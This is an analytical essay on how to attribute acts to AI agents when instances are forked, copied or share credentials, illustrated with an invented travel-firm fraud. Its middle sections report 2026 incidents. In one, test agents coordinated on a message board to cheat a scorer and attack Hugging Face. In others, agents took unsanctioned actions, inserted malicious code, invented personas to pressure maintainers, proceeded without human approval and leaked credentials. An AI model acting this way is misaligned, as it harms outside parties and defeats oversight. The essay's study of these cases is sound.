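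A session identifier is not a good reason to keep one of the equations and drop the other. The original session usually keeps its identifier while the fork gets a new one, but both branches start with the same weights and the same history, and Calder could delete the original session and carry on with the fork without any hotel noticing. The identifier helps an investigator find the right record, but it is no reason to trust one branch more than the other.

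### Parfit and Lewis

The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed splitting in *Personal Identity* (1971) and again in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a surgeon who transplants the two halves of a patient's brain into two different bodies. Both people who wake up remember the patient's life and have the patient's character. If only one half had survived the operation, most people would say the patient had survived. Parfit asked how the survival of the other half as well could mean that the patient had not.

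Parfit concluded that the patient is not identical to either person but loses nothing that matters. What matters is a relation he called R, which consists of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and overlapping chains of these connections, provided they have the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, R can hold between one person and two later ones, and the connections can be many or few. Someone who knows all the connections knows everything there is to know about the case. He compared asking whether the patient "really" is one of the two to asking whether a club that lapsed and restarted years later is the same club.

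Parfit thought it defensible to hold that people deserve less punishment for an old crime if few psychological connections remain between them and the person who committed it. His example was a ninety-year-old Nobel peace laureate who confesses to having injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty.

David Lewis wanted to keep the ordinary belief that identity is what matters in survival. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he treated a person as a series of stages spread over time. The stages of one person all bear relation R (mental continuity and connectedness) to one another, and no other stage bears R to all of them. After a split, the stages of one successor do not bear R to those of the other, so there are two people. Both include the stages before the split, so on this view there were two people all along.

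That seems to put two people in the surgeon's waiting room when there is only one patient. Lewis answered that a pedestrian who crosses two roads where they have merged crosses only one road, and that people in the waiting room can be counted the same way. Parfit objected that one of the two might die soon after the operation, even though the patient had wanted to live on. In a 1983 postscript, Lewis replied that the patient's thoughts before the split belong to both people, so the patient cannot wish for one in particular to survive, only for at least one of them to survive.

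### The grove in Utah

Parfit and Lewis both rely on relation R, which includes memory and character. In a human being these occur together because one brain carries them all, but in AI systems one can be present without the other. All forty copies of Calder's booking agent have whatever character the weights and instructions supply, but the Vienna instance has none of the Lisbon instance's memories. A fork of the Lisbon instance has both its character and its memories.

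Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* begins with a similar case in botany. Pando is a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, with around 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, which is a reason to count each tree separately, but their shared genes and roots are a reason to count the grove as one organism. A cutting planted far away, or a branch from another aspen grafted onto a Pando trunk, would be harder to classify. Kulveit thinks the individuality of AI systems is often closer to Pando's than to that of humans, and he sets out several possible boundaries.

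| Boundary | What falls inside it |
|---|---|
| Conversation | one session and the personality that takes shape in it |
| Model | every conversation that runs on the same weights |
| Model family | successive versions that keep a name and a fairly steady character |
| Character | a stable persona, which one set of weights may share with other personas and which another model could take on |
| Collective | many AIs with similar training that behave alike without a central plan |

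Kulveit argues that people who assume AIs have a human kind of self overestimate how stable an AI's goals are, since its behaviour varies with context. They also underestimate how easily separate AIs can cooperate. Two systems with the same training can each treat their own likely choice as evidence of what the other will choose, and so coordinate without communicating. He compares this to fencing with a toothpick in each hand, where a real fight is hard because you know what each hand will do next.

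Kulveit argues mostly by analogy. He also includes stories he asked ChatGPT to write about AIs that copy themselves or quietly coordinate, and counts them as some evidence that models can think this way. They are poor evidence that copies do coordinate, since a model can write convincingly about behavior it doesn't engage in. The essay is most useful for attribution as a warning that several boundaries can be sensible at once, because people draw them for different purposes.

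### One fork, three acts

Anyone dealing with a forked instance needs to know whether both branches answer for what the original did, whether either answers for what the other does later, and whether sharing memory makes them one agent again. An instance has no money to pay compensation, so here a branch "answers for" an act if the act gives other people a reason to stop that branch, inspect it or reduce its permissions.

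In an invented example, the Lisbon instance is trying to hold forty rooms at the Hotel Aurora. At 9.30 on Monday 2 March 2026, it falsely tells the hotel that Calder has paid a deposit. At noon, Calder's software forks it. The Aurora branch continues negotiating, and the Bela branch approaches a rival, the Hotel Bela. At three o'clock, the Aurora branch forges a receipt for the deposit. On Wednesday 4 March, the Bela branch loads the Aurora branch's saved notes, finds the receipt and sends a version of it to the Hotel Bela.

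Lewis would attribute the 9.30 lie to both branches, since the stage that told it belongs to each of them. Parfit would say that neither branch is identical to the instance that lied, but that both remember lying and still have the aim the lie served. At 12.01, any reason to distrust an unforked Lisbon instance is a reason to distrust each branch. On either account, Calder should inspect both branches, though the hotel is still owed only one deposit.

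That answer depends on which saved state the fork started from. If the software had built the Bela branch from a copy saved at nine o'clock, the branch would contain no trace of the lie, even though it was created at noon. An investigator who knows only when a branch was created could blame it for something that isn't in its past.

On both accounts, the three o'clock forgery belongs to the Aurora branch alone, because nothing passed between the branches that afternoon. If the instance had decided before noon to forge a receipt should the hotel ask for proof, both branches would carry that plan. Lewis's reply to Parfit implies that no plan made before a split can belong to only one branch. Calder would have good reason to stop the Bela branch before it acted, although that branch would not yet have forged anything. Arbel and colleagues would treat the branches as one agent only if each was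 as content with the other's success as with its own, as the twins Anna and Betty are in their example.

Wednesday's loading of the notes is harder to judge. Parfit counted people as strongly connected over a day if they had at least half the usual number of daily connections, and one borrowed receipt would fall well short of that. If the Bela branch loaded the Aurora branch's whole conversation, it might meet the threshold. A human who reads a friend's diary learns what the friend did without remembering doing it. The difference between learning and remembering is much smaller for a language model, because an instance's own past also reaches it as text in its context.

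On Lewis's account, a full transfer of this kind would add a third agent, made up of the shared Monday morning, the Aurora branch's Monday afternoon and the Bela branch after Wednesday's transfer. The number of agents that told the lie at 9.30 would then depend on what somebody loaded two days later. Lewis could still count one agent at 9.30, as with the merged roads, but an investigator would find this an odd way to identify suspects.

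It is simpler to separate the past act from the present danger. Loading the notes does not make the Bela branch the sender of Monday's receipt, but it does give that branch a working forgery and an example of its use, so Calder's reasons for stopping the Aurora branch apply to it as well. Zhao and Zhao would add that only one branch can have the authority to continue as the persistent agent, however much both remember.

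Kulveit's wider boundaries change these answers. Someone who treats the model as the agent would attribute all three acts to it, along with everything the hospital's and the games studio's copies did that day. That attribution is useless to the Hotel Aurora but reasonable for a developer looking for a fault in the weights.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

Real copies have since had the chance to act together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

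The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

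Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. So the agents were copies of two models, but not forks, because each run began with its own task and no shared history.

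Some of the agents had identical tasks and called each other "exact duplicates". The agent that founded the board named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived, chose a different name to avoid confusion and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent it a file of findings. The newcomer had a larger budget, and in its reasoning it called the founder its predecessor. The newcomer then began assigning work to hundreds of agents. The founder was still running, and later tested a technique that others had developed.

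The two therefore had the same task and, after the handover, much of the same knowledge, but they worked as separate agents with different roles. This was usual on the board, where Wijk and colleagues found that a name generally referred to one consistent agent and that agents tried to avoid being mistaken for each other. When one agent accidentally posted under another's name, it admitted the mistake on the board, and some agents began signing their messages.

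The agents' memories were less reliable than their names because the machines they ran on sometimes reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and one agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending. A reset is structurally a fork in which one branch has ended, since the lost hours and the resumed run both follow from the same saved state. On Parfit's account, the resumed agent has few direct connections to the lost hours. An investigator would still sensibly file the messages under the same run, but that would not establish whether the agent still has the plans they describe.

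### The five hundred that did not join

The figures don't show that the remaining 500 agents were copies that declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the board around the time of the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it started. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. At most about 53 of that group held back, so about 450 of the non-participants came from outside it. The investigators give no breakdown of these. Some agents had stopped running on 9 July, two days before the attack took off, so they had no opportunity to join or refuse.

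A few agents did refuse some actions. One saw another agent uploading malicious files and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a third agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Such cases were rare, and most of the ethical doubts that agents expressed did not change what they did. Still, the refusals show that copies in much the same situation did not always act the same way.

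Many more agents never reached the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents took part in it. The rest included other models, and many had solvable tasks and no reason to go looking. Even so, a count that starts from the 1,200 overstates how much the copies acted together, because it leaves out nearly all of them.

Communication made a large difference among the agents that did meet. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were working on the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, participation rose to over 90 per cent. The information on the board had changed in that time but the weights had not, so shared memory can be a better guide than weights or ancestry to which agents will act next.

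Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the motives stated in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven sought access to the software that scored the test, or information about it, and 89 sought solutions to their task or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning a favour. Most of the 100 stood to gain individually, as competitors do when they pool information.

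Other agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which looks more like a shared goal. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail. But many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had seen the flag by cheating and wrongly believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before agreeing to end its run, then reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

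Agents with more at stake were less willing to take part. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared it, but removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and apparently went ahead only after a third agent pressed it to keep its word, which Betty would not have had to do with Anna.

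Some of the agents' behavior fits Kulveit's idea of cooperation without a plan. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender was the same or a similar model working on a similar problem. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without learning the idea from each other. The investigators also saw no agents free-riding on others' work. Part of this may have a simpler explanation, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

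Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover over 90 per cent of the activity on the board that week. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators warn that it made mistakes, might have misled them, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it described. It was also one of the two models under investigation. These problems make the accounts of motive less reliable than the message counts.

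### One run in twelve

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits.

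AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July and has found no resulting harm.

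The actions were unevenly spread between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to act this way under these conditions. But counting actions makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was, because 34 of the model's 43 runs contained no such action and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity.

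The nine runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them, so a later run may have misbehaved partly because of what an earlier one left behind. None of these runs was a fork of another, but in the terms used here they belong to one lineage because credentials passed between them. The nine bad runs could therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to go outside the test.

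In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI also can't say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### A simulation with GPT-6 Astra

Independent evaluations of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, avoided that danger because the attacks in them were simulated. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, summarizes tests described in OpenAI's documentation. It reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra also created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a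 human's approval.

Copies of a model can share a tendency without all committing the same act, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model attacks in three out of ten runs of a test, and ten copies run under the same conditions without any contact. On average, three will attack and seven will not. The chance that at least one will attack is 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A developer could therefore be almost certain that some copy would attack without knowing which.

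Because the tendency belongs to the model as configured for the test, it is a reason to restrict every copy that runs in that configuration. The attack should be recorded only against the copies that carried it out, since the other seven of the ten did not. Those seven have not been shown to be safe, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same applies to a single run.

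The calculation also assumes that the copies have no contact. If one copy can tell the others that an attack works, as happened in July, their choices are no longer independent. A rate measured on isolated copies may then be far too low for copies that share a message board.

### What would show a single agent

To establish that copies act as one agent, evidence would have to show that a copy values another copy's success as much as its own when the two conflict. Similar behaviour is not enough, because copies with the same weights often respond to similar inputs in similar ways. Exchanging messages and dividing labour are not enough either, since separate people do both.

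An experimenter could test this by forking an instance that has a good chance of completing its task and letting only one branch succeed. Each branch would learn which of them was better placed to succeed, and could then step aside or compete. The volunteers on the ExploitGym board are weak evidence because most believed they had already failed, so in this test a branch that steps aside must be giving up a real chance of success. The branches should also be unable to communicate once they have been given the choice, so that neither can pressure the other.

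The experimenter would then repeat the test with different beneficiaries. If a branch steps aside for its own fork but not for a fresh copy of the same deployment, their shared history explains the difference, and the two branches make up one agent. If it steps aside for any copy with the same weights, whatever the copy's instructions, there is a case for treating the model as the agent. If it steps aside for another developer's model with the same goal, the group that Arbel and colleagues describe is real, at least for that goal. If it steps aside for every agent, even one with a different goal, the experimenter has probably found only that training made it helpful.

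## Whether records and credentials can show which unit acted

An experimenter who forks an instance knows which branch is which because she made them both, but someone investigating a fraud has only the records that computers happened to keep, such as logins, keys and payment logs. These may show when Calder's payment account was used, but not whether the Lisbon instance, one of its siblings or a thief used it.

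### What each record identifies

An API key is a string of characters that one program sends to another company's system with each request. The receiving system looks up the key and logs the account it belongs to. If all forty copies of Calder's booking agent send the same key, the bank can't tell from its log which copy made a request. If Calder's payroll script sends it too, the log doesn't even show whether the request came from an AI agent.

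A user login identifies a person's account. Suppose Priya, who runs the Lisbon tour at Calder, lets the booking agent work through her login. The bank then logs the agent's payments as hers. This record helps anyone looking for the principal, but it doesn't show whether Priya or the agent made a given payment.

A workload certificate identifies a running process. Under SPIFFE, the standard that Otsuka and colleagues consider the most mature, these certificates are short-lived. Before a process receives one, software on its machine checks details such as which account started the process and which package of code it runs from. A rogue process on the same machine therefore can't get another process's certificate just by requesting it. An investigator could use the certificate to learn which machine and process sent a request.

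*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE authenticates the running container but not the weights inside it. Only Calder's own log could connect the process to the Lisbon instance's conversation.

A delegated token can name two parties. The booking agent sends Calder's login service its own credential along with Priya's token, and receives a new token with separate fields naming Priya as the user and the booking agent as the actor. A system that receives the new token can check both names, so it no longer has to treat the agent's act as Priya's. But the second name is usually the one under which Calder registered the software, and all forty copies share it. The token therefore identifies a principal and a deployment, and would identify an instance only if Calder added something like the instance IDs that Chan and colleagues propose.

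Anyone who copies a key or an ordinary token can use it, which also weakens most of these records as evidence. A newer kind of token works only with a separate private key. The holder uses that key to sign each request, including details such as the time and the address, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it alone. This makes the record better evidence, though it shows only that something with access to the private key signed the request.

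### One payment

In an invented example, Priya asks the booking agent to pay a £1,200 deposit to the Hotel Aurora. The agent passes the job to a payment sub-agent that Calder rents from another firm, Tollgate. The sub-agent pays the hotel through a card processor.

At the start, Calder's login service has a record of Priya signing in and has issued a token that names her and the booking agent. Any system at Calder that reads the token can identify who asked for the payment and what is carrying out the request.

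Attribution becomes difficult when the booking agent hands the job to Tollgate. If the booking agent shares its own token with the sub-agent, the sub-agent's actions will look like the booking agent's. Calder's login service could instead issue a token that names the sub-agent, but the card processor has no dealings with that service and no reason to trust it. It is easiest for the sub-agent to pay with Tollgate's own key and put Calder's booking number in the reference field.

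The hotel then receives £1,200 from Tollgate with a booking number attached. It can verify that Tollgate paid, but because anyone could have typed the booking number, it can't verify that Calder's agent asked for the payment, that Priya authorised the agent, or that she authorised this amount.

If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the police can still work backwards. The processor's log leads to Tollgate's key, Tollgate's log may show a request from Calder, and Calder's log may show Priya's token. Each step depends on a different firm having kept its records and on the entries matching. Otsuka and colleagues report that no standard ensures that logs from different organisations are consistent or even in compatible formats. If Tollgate recorded only that a customer's agent had sent the request, the police cannot trace the payment any further through the logs.

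A chain can also break inside one firm. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to software and data. Otsuka and colleagues list several ways it loses evidence. An agent that has logged in to an MCP server can generally use every tool on it without a further check. Each tool may keep a separate log, and a tool call includes no verifiable reference to the user's consent. If Priya's request led the agent to search the hotel file, change an account number and send an email, Calder could find three entries in three logs with nothing to connect them to her.

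Calder could make later changes to the logs detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. This would not have exposed the instance that wrote a false record of a telephone call, because the entry was false when the instance wrote it.

### How many firms could tell

Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared keys. They also report that only 21.9 per cent treat agents as independent identities, and say the rest use credentials inherited from human users. They cite *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents.

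The size and makeup of the sample are uncertain. Gravitee's (2026) press release describes a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents but includes neither percentage. A blog post by The Nexus Guard, *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, describes a survey of more than 900 executives and practitioners and credits it to a different firm, AGAT Software. This is probably the same survey, because the post gives both percentages and another figure that Otsuka and colleagues take from Gravitee, the 24.4 per cent of organisations that can fully see which agents communicate with one another. Claw Times, relaying VentureBeat, also attributes the 45.6 per cent to Gravitee.

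The Nexus Guard also words the finding differently, reporting that 45.6 per cent of technical teams use shared keys when agents authenticate to one another. If that wording is right, the question is separate from whether a firm treats its agents as independent identities, and one firm could answer yes to both. It would then be wrong to add the two figures and conclude that the remaining 32.5 per cent of organisations use human credentials. Another of Gravitee's figures has been reversed in the retelling. Otsuka and colleagues give 47.1 per cent as the average share of agents that firms monitor or secure, while the press release gives 47 per cent as the share that they don't.

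The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for Aembit, a security vendor. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of organisations gave agents their own identity, 43 per cent used a shared or generic account and 31 per cent let agents work under a human user's identity. The figures overlap because many organisations do more than one of these. According to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*, 68 per cent of organisations in the same survey couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

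*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the largest and most recent survey, in which Postman, a maker of API development tools, asked nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about agents. About a third of companies gave each agent its own identity, and three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program. Fewer than a quarter kept a list of the agents they ran.

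Well-organised firms do not necessarily have clearer records. Postman found that companies that design their APIs before the surrounding software were more likely than others to give every agent an identity, but also more likely to let agents share ordinary credentials (43.2 per cent, against 23.0 per cent of other companies). The first group runs more agents, which may explain the difference. The survey shows only a correlation, and the first group included more executives, who may not know what their teams do.

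These samples come mostly from people who answer technology companies' questionnaires, and the surveys ask different questions, so 21.9 per cent is too exact a figure to rely on. A safer estimate is that between a fifth and a little over a third of the organisations surveyed give agents separate identities. Even then, each identity may belong to a deployment and be shared by forty copies.

Poor records can be a problem even when nobody is trying to hide. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. The administrator said finding the cause "took forever" because the company kept almost no audit trail for non-human accounts. Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without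 human sign-off, while 49 per cent can audit every action an agent takes.

### Chains of several delegations

Good standards exist for a single delegation, but none is ready for several in a row. OAuth, the system behind most "sign in with" buttons, is designed for a person approving one program's access to one service. The token that names both Priya and the booking agent extends this by one step. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, at the third or fourth step, which person had authorised which agent to do what.

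A chain of delegations should follow a rule called scope attenuation, under which each step may narrow the permissions but never widen them. Suppose Priya allows the booking agent to spend up to £2,000 on hotels in Lisbon. The agent may then allow Tollgate's sub-agent to make one payment of £1,200 to the Hotel Aurora, but not to spend £3,000 or book flights. To check that the rule was followed, the card processor would need to see every permission in the chain, signed by whoever granted it.

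Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons why it can't. No widely used token carries a verifiable chain of this kind. Systems also describe permissions in different terms, so even a complete chain would be hard to check. For example, Calder's permission might read "Lisbon accommodation, £2,000" and Tollgate's "payments: create". A computer can't tell whether Tollgate's permission is narrower than Calder's unless somebody has defined how the two relate.

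The need for such a standard grows as more agents delegate. According to The Nexus Guard's post, 25.5 per cent of deployed agents can create and instruct other agents.

By April 2026, when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed work on the problem, two standards organisations had begun to address it, one governmental and one not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents in February and took comments until 2 April. One of its five subjects is non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops a party from later denying what it did. The others are authentication, authorisation, governance and protection against planted instructions. In the paper, NIST describes what it wants to work on but gives no guidance on how to build anything. On 17 February NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative,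 which is meant to produce standards on these subjects that let different firms' systems work together.

A March 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, combines workload certificates with OAuth and signed requests. It sets out three ways to tie an agent to its human or corporate owner and calls for audit trails. The draft was an individual submission without IETF endorsement, and its security considerations section read "TODO Security". IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and most never become standards.

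A finished standard would show that Priya's authority reached Tollgate's sub-agent, but not that the sub-agent used it as she wished, because an agent misled by a fraudster can still present a valid chain.

### Why a copy cannot prove that it is the original

Suppose Calder does everything right and gives the Lisbon instance its own credential. Someone then copies the instance, with its files, to a second server. If the bank asks both instances to sign a random number with the private key, both return the correct signature. If it asks what the Hotel Aurora wrote on Monday, both answer correctly. Anything a program can present as proof is data it can read, so whoever copies the program's files and memory also copies the proof.

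If the bank expects requests numbered in order and receives two different requests numbered 58, it knows that two programs are using the same credential, but not which of them Calder started. The copy might have sent its request first, in which case the bank would reject the original's request.

Ramil and colleagues propose to identify an agent by four things together: a fingerprint of its model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a link to a responsible person. They leave special hardware out of the design so that it will work widely. The fingerprints could show that someone had secretly replaced the agent's model with a malicious one. They would not distinguish two faithful copies, which have the same weights and tend to behave alike. If the copier also took the key, it would not distinguish the copies either, because both would have it.

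Hardware helps because a chip can hold a key that it never releases. A program running on the chip can use the key to sign something but can't read it, so a copy of the program on another machine won't have the key. Some processors also have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs code the machine's operator can't access. The processor can send the bank a signed statement of which code is running there.

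That statement doesn't prove uniqueness by itself, because it contains a measurement of the code, and the same code in a second sealed area has the same measurement. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that such hardware makes cloning harder but doesn't rule it out. The bank would have to tie the credential to one chip and refuse all others, and Calder would need the bank's agreement whenever it moved the instance to another machine. This arrangement would be hard to apply to a conversation whose successive steps run in different states, as Beckmann and Butlin describe.

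The lack of proof also matters when services count agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe hundreds of copies that present one credential to inflate a vote or a reputation score. Someone could also register hundreds of agents separately, each with a valid credential, and run them all. A hotel-review site might then mistake one operator for many, even though its records contained no forged signatures.

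### What possession shows

If a log shows that somebody used the Lisbon instance's key at 3.12, whoever made the request had access to the key. Whether the Lisbon instance made the request depends on who else had access, and others can obtain a credential in several ways.

| | What happens | What a log entry under the credential supports |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The holder authorises another agent to act within limits, and a record names both | The named agent acted on the holder's authority, provided that the record is verifiable |
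| Sharing | Several agents or people use the same credential with the holder's knowledge | One of those who share it acted |
| Theft | Someone takes the credential without permission | Someone who had obtained it acted; the holder may be a victim |
| Impersonation | An agent presents itself as another agent or as a person | Nothing about the one named, until a separate record confirms it |

The categories can overlap. A thief who uses Priya's password also impersonates her. An assistant who logs in as Priya with her permission steals nothing, but still impersonates her in the sense that the bank sees only her name. The unclaimed agent in the home-network story may have impersonated a Claude by typing the name, without any credential.

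The log entry may be identical in all these cases, so an investigator usually needs other records to tell them apart. Suppose forty copies share a key and one of them has paid a fraudster. If nothing else distinguishes the copies, each has a one in forty chance of being responsible. The hosting company's log then shows that only three were running at 3.12, which raises the chance for each of those to one in three. Calder reads the three conversations and finds the order to pay in one of them. If it had found the order in none, the most likely explanations would be that an outsider has the key or that the histories are incomplete. Calder would then have to start again, because the odds at each stage assumed that the key had not leaked.

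It is often unsafe to assume that the agent given a credential is the one that used it. In 2026 tests by Okta, a company that sells login systems, agents disclosed credentials. The tests can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that a key given to an agent may not stay with it. In a survey by the password company 1Password, reported by Help Net Security, 47 per cent of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool output. About a quarter of developers wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files, where anyone who can read the file can copy them.

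If an agent gives its key to a stranger, who then uses it to make a payment, the payment is the stranger's act. The disclosure is a separate event with its own cause, perhaps a planted instruction or a fault in the weights. An investigator who treats the payment as proof that the agent is dishonest would confuse the two events, and might shut down an instance that did nothing after 2.50 while the stranger goes on using the key.

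Calder can avoid some of this by never giving agents the key. A credential vault keeps the key and gives each agent a reference that is useless elsewhere. To make a payment, an agent presents its reference to the vault, which either makes the payment or issues a token valid only for that request. Disclosing the reference therefore reveals much less than disclosing the key. If every copy has a different reference, the vault's log can also show which copy's reference was used. An attacker who has hijacked the Lisbon instance could still pay through the vault, but the log would point to the right instance.

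Losing evidence about one unit does not always mean losing evidence about the others. The key that the forty copies share cannot show which copy acted, but it still identifies the deployment if nobody outside Calder has it. If Calder also lends the key to Tollgate, the log shows only the account holder's name, not which firm's agent acted.

### The breach notified in Spain

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, had very little of this evidence when it announced on 14 September 2026 the first notification it had received of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the facts came from the organisation that suffered the breach, and the agency was still reviewing them.

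The agent scanned what the agency called "generic files" and logged in. It then searched the application for weaknesses by itself, found one, changed personal data and looked at invoices.

The notice says the agent used a widely known language model but does not name it. The agency added that the agent's use of the model did not mean that the model or its provider's systems had been compromised. Nobody could tell from these facts whether the weights had a fault that other users should worry about.

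It does not describe the deployment's instructions, tools or configuration. It also does not identify an instance or indicate whether one copy did all the work. The phrase "an agent" could refer to a single session or to several that shared their findings.

The principal is a little clearer. The agency described a third party who used the agent for several stages of the attack with limited human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* quotes the agency's statement that the agent served "as an instrument", and infers that an attacker directed the agent and it did not go rogue. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* goes further and reports that an individual deployed it. Neither the agency nor the two articles name that person, and the agency didn't name the affected organisation either.

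The login is the most promising lead. If the agent used an existing account, the organisation's log will contain the name of the account's owner, who may be another victim. The published reports do not specify whose account it was or what the agent found in the scanned files that let it log in. The organisation can check when the account was active and where the connection came from, but the instructions that started the agent would be in the attacker's files or the model provider's records. Investigators would have to identify the provider before they could ask for those instructions.

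## Which accounts a freeze reaches under each unit

A bank that sees stolen money leaving an account can't wait for a model provider to hand over its records. It can freeze the account first and look for whoever was responsible afterwards. The bank can reverse a mistaken freeze because the money stays in the account, although the owner may miss a payroll in the meantime. How many accounts the bank freezes depends heavily on the unit of attribution it chooses.

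### Eleven harmful accounts

In this invented case, agents that run one model use 10,000 payment accounts. Calder Tours owns 30 of them. Its booking agent uses 12, and its other agents use the remaining 18 to pay staff and coach companies. The hospital, the games studio and thousands of other customers own nearly all the rest.

An email from a fraudster hijacks the Lisbon instance, which sends him travellers' money from 3 of the 12 accounts and saves his account number in the hotel file. The instance then copies itself to a server he has rented and gives the copy the keys to 2 more of the 12. The copy steals from those 2 accounts and opens 2 of its own in the name of a company nobody at Calder has heard of. Sibling instances read the false number in the hotel file and pay it from 4 more of the 12. The siblings that use the last 3 accounts have also read the file, but have so far paid only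 real hotels.

Eleven accounts have now done harm (3 + 2 + 2 + 4), and nine of them are Calder's.

| Unit | Accounts frozen | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones frozen | Harmful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Deployment | 12 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Principal | 30 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Model | 10,000 | 11 | 9,989 | 0 |
| Lineage, with complete records | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 |

Freezing the Lisbon instance's accounts harms nobody innocent, but most of the theft continues. Freezing the deployment's accounts stops three times as many harmful ones. It also stops three harmless accounts, but these are at some risk anyway because the instances that use them have the false number in memory and might pay it next.

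Freezing everything Calder owns catches the same nine accounts and also stops the company from paying its staff. On these figures, freezing by deployment is plainly better, but a bank may be unable to do it. All thirty accounts are in Calder's name, and the bank's records may not show which twelve the booking agent uses. The bank would need to get a list from Calder and trust that it was accurate.

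Freezing by model stops every harmful account, but only about one in 900 of the accounts it stops is harmful. It would also be very hard to carry out, because the developer knows its customers but may not know which accounts their agents use, and the banks don't know which model is behind each account.

A freeze works best when the unit is the lineage. It reaches all twelve of the deployment's accounts, because the Lisbon instance held the keys to five and siblings that read the hotel file use the other seven. It also reaches the copy's two accounts.

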